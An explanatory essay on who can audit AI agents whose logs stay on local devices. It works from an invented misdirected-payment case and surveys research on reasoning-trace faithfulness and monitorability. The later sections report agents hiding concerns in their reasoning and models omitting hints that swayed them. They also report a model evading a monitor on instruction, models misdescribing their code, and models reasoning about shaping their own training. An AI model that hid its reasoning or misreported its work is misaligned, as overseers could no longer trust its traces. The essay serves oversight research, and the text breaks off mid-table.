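# Who can audit an AI agent whose reasoning records stay on the user's device

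## Local reasoning records and the people who may want to read them

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, so it can take actions such as reading files, sending messages or making payments. Unlike a chatbot, which answers a question and stops, an agent gets a goal, works out the steps and carries them out, often with nobody watching each one. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), which deals with security incidents, adopts a European Union definition based on the same difference, in which such systems act with limited human interaction "to fulfill goals rather than isolated tasks".

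Some agents keep the log of their work only on the user's computer. This protects the user's privacy, but when an agent makes a serious mistake, only the user, who is one of the people involved, has the best evidence of how it happened.

The model only produces text. The agent software around it, which Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) call "scaffolding" in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, does the rest. When the user types an instruction, the agent software adds it to the standing instructions written by the software's maker and sends both to the model. The model writes a reasoning trace, which is the working it produces before an answer or action, and then a request, for example to open a file. The agent software opens the file, adds its contents to the conversation and calls the model again. This repeats until the job is done or the agent stops without finishing. The agent software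 also logs the prompts, reasoning, tool calls and results. A log stored on the user's device is a local record. It holds what the agent read as well as what it did, which matters a good deal for privacy.

### A misdirected payment

In an invented case, a freelance bookkeeper tells the agent on a laptop to pay a supplier's invoice for a client. The agent searches the mailbox for the payment details and finds a forged email, apparently from the supplier, announcing a new bank account. It treats the email as genuine and sends €8,400 from the client's account to the fraudster's. The model runs on a provider's servers under zero data retention, which means the provider does not keep prompts and answers after processing them, so the only full record is on the laptop.

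This kind of fraud is old. *How to spot a fake AI-generated invoice* (2026), a guide from the accountants' professional body ICAEW, describes an Australian construction firm that paid AU$900,000 on an altered invoice in 2024. Criminals had got into the supplier's system and changed the account details, and the email came from the supplier's real address. Human staff made the payment, and the bank later recovered most of it.

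Whether an agent would make the same mistake depends heavily on the model. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 363 scam websites for *ScamWorld* and sent agents running on six different models to them on ordinary errands. The agents went through with the harmful step in 11% to 35% of cases, depending on the model. The range was 10% to 39% for the frauds they class as payment diversion, which are probably the closest to the bookkeeper's case. In *Agent Money Benchmark*, Chen, Hsieh and Fu (2026) gave 12 models 80 payment tasks each, with small budgets and simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. Three models completed 79 of the 80 tasks without a payment or budget error. The weakest model passed 2 of the 26 tasks built around dishonest sellers.

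Neither experiment used a forged email in a bookkeeper's inbox, so they don't give the odds for this case. They do show that an investigator would need to know both which model was running and what the bookkeeper typed. When Wu and colleagues added one sentence to the user's request warning that some websites might be scams, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points across the three models they tried it on.

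### What makes an examination an audit

An audit looks back at particular conduct by an agent and ends in a verdict from someone entitled to judge it. A developer debugging the agent may read the same log, but wants the program to work next time and does not need to decide who was at fault. Continuous monitoring follows runs as they happen, usually many of them, to catch trouble early.

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) splits that verdict into five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with the rules, who was responsible, and whether the evidence is trustworthy. The paper also argues that software that blocks bad actions doesn't make audits less important, because the actions it allows still need a trace, as do human decisions to override a block. The bookkeeper's software allowed the payment, so blocking can no longer help in this case.

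Their third question sometimes can't be answered from the log, which may surprise people outside the field. Suppose the bookkeeper had agreed with the client that no money would go to a new account number until someone had phoned the supplier. The log might show that the agent kept this rule or that it broke it. But if the log has no entries for approvals or phone calls, even someone who has the laptop can't tell from it which happened, however many other events it contains. Nian and colleagues state in a formal proposition that if a rule depends on information that none of the relevant entries hold, the record cannot settle whether the agent kept the rule.

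### What "never leaves the device" covers

Makers of agent software like to promise that data stays on the user's machine. Three different arrangements hide behind such promises.

In the strictest case, both the model and the log are on the device. *Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) discusses agents of this kind, which run on personal hardware, where no central provider controls a log and the user is provider, deployer and overseer at once. (In EU law, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority, except for personal non-professional use.) If the laptop's owner deletes the record, there is no company that might have another copy.

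More commonly, the log is on the device and the model runs elsewhere. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, documents a version of its desktop app that organisations connect to a model provider they choose. The app writes a session log and does not send that file anywhere, but it sends the conversation to the provider with each request, and parts of the conversation can also leave through web searches and connected services. According to the documentation for Claude Science, another Anthropic product, each request includes the conversation so far, including the contents of files the model has read, and Anthropic keeps its own logs of these requests.

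Other providers keep much less. UC San Diego's *TritonAI Harness Privacy Statement* covers a university agent that stores its transcripts on the user's computer and sends selected material through a campus gateway. Models on the university's own servers discard the prompt after answering. The gateway keeps the time of each request, the model, the account and the amount of text processed, but none of the conversation. The logging page for goose, another agent, says its log files are "never sent to external servers" but adds an important caveat about the models and tools the agent uses.

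The third arrangement stores the log in cloud storage that the customer controls. For instance, an organisation can have its desktop agents export their activity to its own collection point, and Anthropic states that it does not receive the exported content. The customer then still has a copy if a laptop is lost, but the model's maker may not have one.

Only the first arrangement strictly fits "never leaves the device", and even there the phrase can apply only to the record. If the agent sends an email or a payment, the recipient will usually have a trace of it. With a remote model, the log file stays on the device, but most of its contents go to the provider piece by piece. With customer-controlled cloud storage, the phrase is false, although "never reaches the model's maker" might be true.

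The bookkeeper has a remote model and a local log. The provider processed the forged email and the model's reasoning about it, then discarded both. Ezell and colleagues acknowledge that a fuller investigation of an incident may not be possible when a customer has zero data retention. They suggest that strict rules on which customers qualify could at least reduce some kinds of incident, such as deliberate misuse.

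### Seven readers with different questions

Several people and organisations now have a reason to open the record on the laptop.

| Who | What they want to know | What they have without the laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeper | Why the agent accepted the new account, and whether it could happen with another client | The full record |
| Client | Whether the bookkeeper gave a careless instruction or skipped an agreed check, and so who bears the loss | The invoice, a bank statement and the bookkeeper's version of events |
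| Bank | Whether the payment had proper authority behind it, and whether any warning went unheeded | The payment order, its time and the receiving account |
| Agent software maker | Whether its program should have stopped to ask for approval | Usage data, if the user shares any |
| Model provider | Whether the model picked up signs of fraud and went ahead anyway | At most the time and size of each request |
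| Regulator | Whether this is one case among many, and whether anyone broke a legal duty | Whatever someone reports |
| Police | Who forged the email and where the money went | The complaint and what the bank hands over |

The police, the model provider and the client need different parts of the record. The police want the forged email with its technical headers and can probably do without the model's reasoning. The model provider needs little except the reasoning. The client's question is the most awkward because it concerns the bookkeeper's own conduct, and the bookkeeper holds the evidence. An honest bookkeeper may want to produce the record, since it could show that the instruction was sensible and the software was at fault, but one who had typed "just pay it, don't bother checking" has a motive to lose it.

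### What the record exposes

The bookkeeper has good reasons not to hand the laptop over. To pay one invoice, the agent may have searched a mailbox and opened a folder of accounts, and the log can contain the text of everything it opened. That text may include the wages, debts and tax troubles of other clients, who had nothing to do with the payment and mostly won't know that the log exists. The log may also contain private questions the bookkeeper asked the same agent between jobs. Some agents also write notes about their user. Anthropic's desktop app can save the user's working preferences, the background to projects and the corrections the user has made, and its agent reads those notes at the start of later sessions. Unlike a bank statement, an agent's log may show why somebody made a payment, in their own words, along with the drafts they decided against.

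Collecting such logs centrally for future inquiries creates a new hazard. The experts whom Pustozerova and colleagues consulted warned that incident reports could leak data and that attackers could target the reporting system. Nian and colleagues, who argue for much fuller records, concede that such records can conflict with data minimisation, the principle in European privacy law that an organisation should hold no more personal data than its purpose requires. They list possible remedies, including redaction and selective recording, but say they have not established which would leave a record good enough for an audit.

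Zhang goes further, arguing that individuals are entitled to a complete and verifiable history of what agents did on their own hardware. This is a strong argument against agent software that logs badly or hides its log from the user. It helps the client much less, since the client needs a claim against the bookkeeper and doesn't dispute the bookkeeper's access to the file.

### What outsiders lose without it

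Outsiders can establish a fair amount without access to the laptop. The bank knows when the €8,400 moved and to which account. In the *ScamWorld* experiments, Wu and colleagues also used the website's event log, rather than the agent's own statements, to establish whether a payment had occurred.

An auditor without the reasoning records mostly loses the explanation for what the agent did. Of 492 runs in which an agent fell for the scam, 220 had the agent explicitly mention a specific risk on that website before going ahead. Wu and colleagues found that in 164 of those 220 runs, the concern appeared in the reasoning but in none of the messages the agent wrote alongside its actions, so a monitor reading only the messages would have missed it. Someone with only the bank's data would see even less.

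The trace could change the whole dispute over the invoice. If it contains a line about the changed account number, followed by the payment, the software maker has to explain why nothing paused the agent at that point. If there is no such line, attention shifts to the model's failure to notice the change or to the quality of the forgery. The bookkeeper's instruction is also relevant. Among deceived agents that expressed a concern, 317 of 354 cited the user's request as their reason for proceeding, and some treated a spending limit as approval of charges the user had never heard of. Wu and colleagues call these stated explanations, not established causes, but the client would still want to read them.

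The loss also affects people who have never met this bookkeeper. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, through which an email with hidden instructions could extract confidential data. Public notices described what the flaw allowed, but not in enough detail to pinpoint why the agent complied. To diagnose that, investigators would need the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning trace. Public incident databases, which rely on news stories and voluntary reports, do not contain these. Microsoft could at least investigate its own product, but when the evidence is on a freelancer's laptop, the maker of the software may never learn that anything went wrong.

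### Who does the authorising

The most widely backed statement on auditing agents is the 2026 Singapore Consensus, an agreement on AI safety research priorities with more than 100 contributors from companies, universities and government institutes in 13 countries. One of the ten principles in its companion report on agents is auditability, which requires that "authorised parties" be able to reconstruct and check what an agent decided and did, both while it is running and afterwards. Under the accompanying guidance, developers should build logs that capture tool calls, results and reasoning, including plans the agent rejected, and should give users a way to inspect them. Deployers should protect the logs and make them tamper-evident, so that later changes can be detected.

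On a company's server, the company decides who is authorised to read the log, because it controls the accounts. On the laptop, the bookkeeper holds the password, and is also the agent's user, the keeper of the record and possibly the person who owes the client €8,400. If only the bookkeeper can authorise a reader, the client gets an audit only when the bookkeeper agrees to one. If the software maker can do it, by building in a way to fetch the log, the promise that the record stays on the device offers little protection. A court or regulator could authorise a reader over the bookkeeper's objection, but somebody would first have to decide what justifies the order and how much of the log it should cover, since the log also records many other people's affairs.

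## What an agent writes to the user's device

The bookkeeper types one sentence asking the agent to pay the supplier's invoice, and some minutes later gets a one-sentence confirmation that it has. In between, the agent software assembles a much longer document, and the local record is whatever part of it the software saves.

### From the prompt to the file

In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) trace how this happens in agents that run on a user's own machine. Their example is a user who wants next week's weather forecast in a spreadsheet. Before calling the model, the software collects the chat history, any saved notes about the user and descriptions of the available tools, and writes them into the system prompt, the model's standing instructions. The system prompt and the user's request become the first two items in a message list.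 The software then adds each round of model output and tool results to the list until the model signals that the task is complete or the software reaches a step limit.

For the invoice, the list might look like this:

1. The system prompt, with the agent's notes about the bookkeeper.
2. The bookkeeper's instruction.
3. Some reasoning, then a request to search the mailbox for the supplier's payment details.
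4. The search results, including the text of the forged email.
5. More reasoning, then a request to pay €8,400 into the new account.
6. The bank's confirmation.
7. The closing message to the bookkeeper.

The bookkeeper may have seen only the second and last items. How much of the rest appears on screen depends on the product and its settings. Pirch and colleagues treat the hidden part as a security concern because it can contain sensitive data. An auditor would also find most of the evidence there.

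An item on this list becomes part of a readable record only if the provider returns it in readable form, the software writes it to disk, and nobody deletes it. Products differ at each step.

### The audit log in Claude Desktop

The version of Claude Desktop that organisations connect to a provider of their choice writes an audit.jsonl file for each chat and each session in Cowork, the app's mode for longer tasks. According to Anthropic's documentation as of December 2026, the file is stored in the session's own folder within the app's data directory. It is plain text with one entry per line, so any text editor can open it.

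The app adds entries to the file as the session runs. They contain the full text of the user's prompts, the model's responses, and all tool inputs and outputs. The file also records permission decisions, the model's name, the token count (tokens are the word fragments providers use to measure and bill text), and "any thinking text that Claude returns", which may be much less than the model produced. Anthropic does not list the system prompt among the contents.

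The app doesn't encrypt the file, so someone who steals the laptop can read it unless the whole disk is encrypted. Other ordinary accounts on the same computer can't open it, but an administrator can. No setting turns the file off or changes what it records, so the bookkeeper can't explain a chat's missing log by saying that logging was off. Sessions in the app's coding mode, however, keep their transcripts elsewhere and don't write this file. Entries may carry a keyed hash, which can help reveal later changes.

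The log lasts no longer than its session. By default, a session stays until the user deletes it, though an organisation can have the app remove idle sessions after a set period. Anthropic warns that users can't undo a deletion and that, apart from exports and copies, most conversation history exists only on the device. When the disk has less than 10 GB free, the app shows a notice with a button that leads to a window for clearing out old chats and tasks. If a bookkeeper deleted a session, the gap in the records would look the same whether they were freeing disk space or destroying evidence.

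The agent's notes about the user remain on the device, as do interactive pages it made during a Cowork task and files in folders the user connected. These might show that the agent worked for this client, but they are unlikely to contain the instruction or the forged email.

Attachments can mislead an examiner. Where the file system allows it, the app stores an attached file as a hard link, a second name for the same file rather than a separate copy. If someone edits the original while the conversation is open, the attachment can change too. The tool results in the log are better evidence of what the model read.

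### How other products differ

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, keeps a similar record. *Codex CLI Session Transcripts* (2026), a guide to the command-line version, describes one dated file per session containing prompts, responses, tool calls and approval decisions, each with a timestamp.

Codex users, however, have more control over their history. OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes one setting that disables local history and another that limits its size. When the history exceeds that limit, Codex deletes the oldest entries. A missing history may therefore mean only that the user turned it off long before anything went wrong.

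Codex chats in the ChatGPT app are also stored off the device. According to OpenAI's *How to archive and delete Codex chats in the ChatGPT app*, a signed-in user's chats stay in the user's account until the user deletes them. OpenAI then removes them from its systems within 30 days, unless it has to keep them for security, safety or legal reasons, or the user had allowed their use for training and OpenAI has already detached them from the account. An investigator who acts quickly might therefore still be able to look for them on OpenAI's systems.

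OpenClaw, an open-source agent, uses a database instead of a text file. The database is on whichever computer runs the Gateway, the program that passes messages between the user and the agent. If that computer is a separate server, seizing the laptop the user typed on may yield very little. According to OpenClaw, the transcript is append-only, meaning the software adds new entries without rewriting old ones, and each entry points to the previous one. Incognito conversations stay inside the running Gateway program, so an examiner probably won't find them in the database.

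When a conversation nears the limit of what a model can take in at once, agent software compresses the earlier parts, a step known as compaction. OpenClaw stores the resulting summaries in its transcript. With Codex, OpenAI's servers do the compressing and return an encrypted block that Codex keeps and sends back but cannot read, according to *Codex Is Still Open Source* (2026), a blog post about the product's logs.

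This could decide who was at fault for the payment. Suppose the bookkeeper had begun a long session by telling the agent never to pay a new account until someone had phoned the supplier. The log would still contain that instruction even if compaction had removed it from the model's context before the payment. A user with only an encrypted block couldn't tell whether that had happened.

Docker Sandboxes, which isolate agents from the rest of a developer's computer, keep audit files that record who made each request, its target and whether the organisation's policy allowed it. Docker says these files never contain prompts, agent output or parameter values. The software writes them only for users whose organisation governs them under a particular licence, so a freelancer wouldn't normally have any.

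If the bookkeeper had such a file, it might show that the agent contacted the bank and that the policy allowed it, but not the amount or the account number. It would reveal almost nothing about the other clients. Since the software never deletes finished files, the record could still be there after the user had deleted the chat.

### Reasoning the user holds but cannot read

The reasoning is the part of the message list a user is least likely to have in full. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, says that users of its models never receive the raw reasoning. Newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return an empty field by default. Developers can request text instead, but they get a summary written by a different model.

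Claude Desktop's audit log can therefore contain at most a summary of the reasoning. If the agent software doesn't request a summary, the log contains no reasoning text.

OpenAI doesn't show developers its models' reasoning either, but each response includes a count of the reasoning tokens, which can range from a few hundred to tens of thousands. The bookkeeper might learn that the model wrote 6,000 reasoning tokens before it paid the fraudster, but wouldn't be able to read them.

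Both companies send the user the full reasoning in encrypted form. *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning*, a cryptographer's blog post, explains why. After the mailbox search, the model needs its earlier reasoning to continue. A provider that stores nothing between requests can't keep that reasoning, so it sends it to the agent software as an encrypted block. The software returns the block unchanged with the next request, and the provider decrypts it for the model. OpenAI includes these blocks by default for customers with zero data retention.

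If the bookkeeper's software saved the blocks, the laptop contains the complete reasoning behind the payment, but only the provider has the key to decrypt it, and the provider has discarded its own copy. An auditor who wanted the original text would need cooperation from both the bookkeeper and the provider, and the bookkeeper could make the text permanently unrecoverable by deleting the session.

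Asking the agent to repeat its reasoning may not help. Anthropic warns that several of its current models might refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in an answer. It says it provides summaries, which preserve the key ideas, to prevent misuse of the raw text.

A summary of the agent's reasoning is often good enough for debugging, but an auditor may need one particular detail, such as a passing remark that the account number had changed. The software maker would have to explain that remark if it appeared in the summary, but its absence would prove little, because the summarising model may have left it out. Such an omission could be serious, since the deceived agents in *ScamWorld* often voiced their concerns only in their reasoning.

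In 2026 OpenAI extended encryption from reasoning to some of the instructions that agents give each other. On a complicated job, a main Codex agent can assign parts of the work to subagents. Until June, the local log showed each assignment in readable text. *Codex Is Still Open Source* gives the example of an instruction to review changes to a login system and report any faults. After a change that OpenAI merged on 5 June, the newer version of the multi-agent system stored an unreadable string instead of the assignment's text. The log still showed the subagent's commands, their output and the files it changed.

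If a subagent deletes the wrong file, the user can no longer tell from the log whether it received a bad instruction or misread a good one. The same would apply to a payment if one agent told another which account to use. The blog post argues convincingly that this loss is more serious than hidden reasoning, because an instruction causes another agent to act.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents* reported that two larger versions of GPT-5.6 required encryption while the smallest did not, and that OpenAI had apparently restored readable instructions for GPT-5.5. OpenAI had given no reason for the encryption. Outsiders suggested that the company wanted to stop competitors from training on the instructions, or to pass them between requests without storing a readable copy on its servers.

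Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, can avoid this problem. If such a model runs on the user's laptop, the laptop generates all the reasoning, and no outside company can withhold it. But the agent software still has to display and save it. Codex can work with local models and has a setting to show raw reasoning when a model emits it. OpenAI cautions that the setting has no visible effect with some models, including its own open-weight gpt-oss. A user who wants a complete trace therefore has to check the software as well as the model.

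### What an investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues proposed a list of the information that could explain an agent incident. The list is not an established standard, and *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026), which cites their work, describes incident analysis in AI safety as "nascent".

They start from three kinds of cause. System factors come from how developers trained and built the agent. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information the agent came across. Cognitive errors are failures to notice something, understand it, choose well or carry out the choice. The term "cognitive errors" describes behaviour, without implying that a model thinks like a person. The table compares the main items on their list with a log like Claude Desktop's.

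| What investigators need | What the local log holds | Who else may have it |
|---|---|---|
| User's prompts | Full text | The provider, unless it discards them |
| Outside information, such as emails | Full text of what the tools returned | The mail service |
| Model's responses and actions | Full text, including the payment request | The bank, for the payment itself |
| Reasoning trace | A summary or nothing | The provider, if someone gives it the encrypted copy |
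| System prompt | Not among the listed contents | The software maker |
| Logs of the software's own components | Permission decisions; separate files cover app and connection events | The software maker, if the user sends a report |
| Model version and settings | The model's name | The provider |
| Design documents, change logs and access to the model | Nothing | The software maker and the provider |
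| Tool versions, access rights and the state of accounts | Tool inputs and results | The user, the bank and the mail service |

The first three rows cover most of what the client wants to know. The file would show exactly what the bookkeeper typed, including any instruction such as "just pay it, don't bother checking". It would also show the forged email as the model received it, the account number the agent put in the payment request, and any permission decision the app recorded before the money moved.

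The file can also rule out some explanations. If the account number in the payment request matches the one in the forged email, the agent didn't mistype it, and the error came earlier. The model may have overlooked the change of account, noticed it without recognising it as a sign of fraud, or recognised the danger and paid anyway. Each error would need a different fix, but the actions look identical in all three cases. Only the reasoning could distinguish them, and only if it is truthful. Ezell and colleagues count the reasoning trace among the few log items that can provide evidence about all three kinds of cause, but it is the item most likely to be missing or shortened.

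The file can also have gaps unrelated to encryption. It records the phone call to the supplier only if somebody mentioned it in the session, and it may lack the forged email's technical headers because it holds only what the mail tool passed to the model. Ezell and colleagues give a similar example, in which a log of what a browser displayed may not reveal that the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Similarly, the bookkeeper might have given the agent standing permission to make payments weeks before, in a session since deleted.

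The file also cannot show whether the agent would do it again. To test that, investigators may need to rerun the task with the same model version, software and complete input. The bookkeeper can supply the email and the instruction, but the software maker would have to provide the system prompt, and the model provider would have to make that version available. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and deployers keep full records of inputs and outputs by default and set up secure access for investigators in serious cases. With zero data retention, the provider has no such record, so a rerun depends on the copy on the laptop.

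## What written reasoning shows about why an agent acted

Suppose the bookkeeper's laptop does hold readable reasoning, and a line just before the payment reads, "The supplier has a new bank, so I'll use the account in the latest email." The client would probably take that as the reason for the payment. An auditor has to be more careful, because the line could support three claims, and each needs different evidence.

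The most modest claim an auditor can make from a reasoning record is that the model wrote it. To support that claim, the auditor needs the original text rather than another model's summary, and some assurance that nobody has edited the file.

Claiming that the words describe what caused the model to pay is a bigger step. Researchers usually call a reasoning trace a "chain of thought", and they call it faithful if it describes what caused the model's output. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, set a demanding standard for faithfulness: the model's internal activity must encode the content of the reasoning step, and that encoding must help cause the output. A log can't show that reasoning meets this standard. Somebody has to experiment on the model by changing its input, reasoning or internal activity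 and seeing whether the output changes.

The strongest claim about written reasoning is that it is complete, so anything missing from it played no part in the agent's action. Experiments can refute this by finding an influence the text omits, but they can't confirm it, because nobody can test every possible influence. People easily assume completeness without realising it, as when they argue, "The reasoning never mentions the new account, so the model didn't notice it."

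### Planting a hint and looking for it

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, which the company released in September, reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to include incriminating information in its reasoning. The overview adds that auditing needs techniques beyond reading that reasoning.

Researchers usually test what a model leaves out of its reasoning by planting information and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025), as summarised in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and counted how often the reasoning acknowledged a hint that had changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so an auditor shouldn't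 take length as a sign of candour. When further training made models exploit hints more often, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the experiment on 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions and 41,832 runs. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The rate at which models acknowledged the hints ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and depended more on the model's family and training than on its size. An auditor therefore can't use a rate measured on one model to judge another. The rates are also imprecise, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

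A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the reasoning traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets the gap as suppression, although a short answer also has less room for acknowledgments. Either way, the agent's closing message to the bookkeeper is a poor substitute for the trace.

Young also describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers, who gave DeepSeek-R1 445 logic puzzles. The model acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A forged email with payment details looks helpful to an agent that doesn't recognise the fraud. If this pattern holds for agents, which it may not, the agent's written reasoning would be unlikely to mention the email that misled it.

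*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects to this way of measuring faithfulness, arguing that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint and that a trace can name a hint that had no real influence on the reasoning. The experiments used three small models and a one-sentence hint attributing an answer to a Stanford professor. This is a fair objection to treating acknowledgment rates as a general score for honesty. It is less helpful to an auditor who wants to know about one particular influence, because a trace that omits that influence won't help, however faithful the rest may be.

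### What a reader can detect

Perhaps an investigator only needs reasoning faithful enough to detect what they are looking for, a property researchers call monitorability. OpenAI measures it with tests from *Monitoring Monitorability* (2025) by Guan and colleagues, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes their design. One model does a task, and a second model, the monitor, answers a question about what the first one did. In some tests, the monitor judges whether a planted change, such as a hint, affected the answer. In others, it identifies which steps the model took on a problem with only a few valid solutions. In the rest, it predicts something the testers can measure, such as whether the model cheated on a coding task.

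The score multiplies the share of positive cases the monitor catches by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72, while one that flags everything scores zero.

OpenAI showed the monitor the reasoning alone, the actions alone, or both. Monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than those that saw only actions, which is a good reason for auditors to want it. But Astra's reasoning was less useful than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths. Astra also scored lower when the monitor could see everything, though its actions alone were easier to judge than Sol's.

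Most of the decline came from Astra writing less. More of its traces were empty or nearly empty, and much of the gap closed when OpenAI compared longer ones, but some remained. In one set of health questions, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, yet Astra wrote what looked like an independent justification. An urgent tone in a forged email could conceivably work the same way. The agent might pay sooner because of the tone but mention only the due date in its reasoning. OpenAI also found that Astra could sometimes escape detection when instructed to, though the test was artificial and provides little evidence about ordinary payments.

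Other developers report mixed results. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) compares what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish. Google DeepMind describes Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than past models, though still legible. Anthropic consistently finds some unfaithful reasoning in its own tests, but less in its more powerful models. None of the three publishes a full set of faithfulness tests. Davies and Bearman would like to see at least three kinds. Planted hints would catch justifications made up after the fact, changes to the reasoning would show whether the model depends on it, and rewording would show whether the exact phrasing carries information a reader can't see.

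Even good evidence is useful only if the reader can assess it. Li and colleagues gave three AI judges some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, that model's final answer and the correct answer. The judges had to label the analysis correct, partially correct or incorrect. On the analyses by one model, DeepSeek-14B, their verdict matched the human label 42% of the time. Answering "correct" every time would have matched it 53% of the time. Across three models, the judges labelled only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

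According to one of those analyses, null characters, which mark the end of a piece of text, would make a program copy more text than it had room for. All the judges accepted this claim, but it was wrong because the program's measuring and copying functions stop at the same null character. Two human experts agreed moderately well on the same task, with a score of 0.56 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges' agreement with either expert was about 0.15. An insurer with thousands of disputed payments might want a model to read the traces, and this result is a reason to test that model on known cases first.

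### When the model has to write things down

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) makes the best-known case for relying on reasoning traces, within limits. It distinguishes tasks for which a model needs to write out its reasoning from tasks for which it merely tends to.

Nearly all leading models are transformers, which pass information up through a stack of layers to produce each token. A transformer can bring a result from an upper layer back to a lower one only by writing a token and reading it again. A long calculation in which every step depends on the one before must therefore pass through the text, which serves as the model's working memory. People may still be unable to understand the text, but models learn from human writing and by default use words much as people do. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier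 experiments as evidence that sufficiently hard tasks force models to reveal their reasoning.

A model can pay an invoice without writing any reasoning, because it only has to find an account number and copy it. If it writes reasoning anyway, it does so out of habit, which is less dependable than need. Reconciling a year of accounts for several clients would probably leave a more informative trace, though a mistake there might be no more harmful than a mistaken payment. Korbak and colleagues accept that some dangerous actions need little reasoning.

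Models can also do more and more without written reasoning. When OpenAI prevented Astra from reasoning, the model could still complete a much wider range of tasks than its predecessors. Tests by the UK AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete without written reasoning may have grown about tenfold.

Even when the task needs the reasoning, the trace may not explain the decision that matters. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* scores traces for legibility and for coverage, which is roughly whether they contain the reasoning needed to reach the output. A trace could include every step from invoice to payment without explaining why the model trusted the email.

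*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether models depend on their written reasoning by inserting mistakes into it, or paraphrasing it, and checking whether the answers changed. The models relied heavily on the text for some tasks and mostly ignored it for others. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. In the invoice case, an investigator could similarly delete the line about the new bank from the reasoning and see whether the model still pays. That is possible with an open-weight model, but not when the provider encrypts the reasoning.

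Access to the model's internals is of limited help. Li and colleagues suppressed a pattern of internal activity associated with identifying a security flaw. The model's verdict changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 when they suppressed random patterns. This is some evidence that the stated step mattered, but the researchers had complete control of the model, which few investigators of an €8,400 loss will have.

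### How training can spoil the evidence

Reasoning traces are useful partly because developers have mostly not shaped them directly. Korbak and colleagues explain that the standard training of reasoning models rewards the final result without directly grading the text that leads to it. The reasoning can therefore contain things that the model has learned to keep out of its answers. Their examples of what models have written while misbehaving or falling for an attack include "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to", which gives an investigator both the action and the model's stated reason for it.

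Suppose a developer starts penalising sentences like that. The model can avoid the penalty by not sending the money, or by sending it and leaving out the sentence, and a grader that checks only the text rewards both equally. Davies and Bearman warn that penalties on particular content push models to hide an intention instead of changing the behaviour. Rewarding pleasant final answers may also affect the reasoning indirectly, since the same parameters often produce both the reasoning and the answers, and a penalty for length may cause the model to skip important steps.

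If an incriminating trace can make a provider liable in a dispute, the provider has a financial reason to train its models to write innocent-looking ones. Korbak and colleagues considered whether developers should show reasoning to users, who could then report problems. They made no recommendation, partly because legal and reputational worries might lead developers to clean up the text. Giving only a few investigators confidential access would reduce the reputational risk but not the liability.

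Avoiding direct training pressure on written reasoning may not be enough to keep it reliable either. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning, yet Astra became much better at controlling what it writes there as training went on. The company is still investigating why.

A case from October 2026 shows both why traces are useful and why they are hard to read. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, occasionally reasoned about how its actions might shape future models. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing routine tests for the safety lab Apollo Research. Nobody had prompted the model to reason this way, and the test environments didn't mention training. In some traces, the model considered that training might reinforce a bad action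 and make similar ones more likely later.

A log of actions alone would probably never have revealed this. But a model that considers how developers might use its output could also start writing its reasoning with them in mind, which would make that reasoning less trustworthy. Højmark and Newman think GLM-5.3 was protecting goals it took to be its developers'. They caution that the same kind of reasoning could preserve bad goals.

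OpenAI had a related difficulty with one of its own models. In some scenarios, the model's reasoning about how it would be graded became so elaborate that researchers struggled to tell whether it thought it was in a test, even though they had the full text.

### Checking the reasoning against the log

The tool calls and their results establish what happened. The written reasoning is closer to testimony about why the agent acted, and an investigator should check it against the calls and results. The bank and the mail service can confirm parts of the log, but no outside party saw the model's reasons.

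*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a forum post by peralice, describes running Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks designed to tempt models into cheating. The model's descriptions of its solutions were so plausible that the author at first suspected the grading software of raising false alarms. But the code used different numbers from the ones in the descriptions, and the differences mattered. The author calls the work very tentative, but the method was sound because it relied on the code when the code and the model's account disagreed.

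For the invoice, an investigator could take the reasoning line by line:

| Line in the reasoning | What to look for in the log | If it isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| "This is the supplier's usual address" | Earlier emails from the supplier, or a saved contact | The model had nothing to compare the address with |
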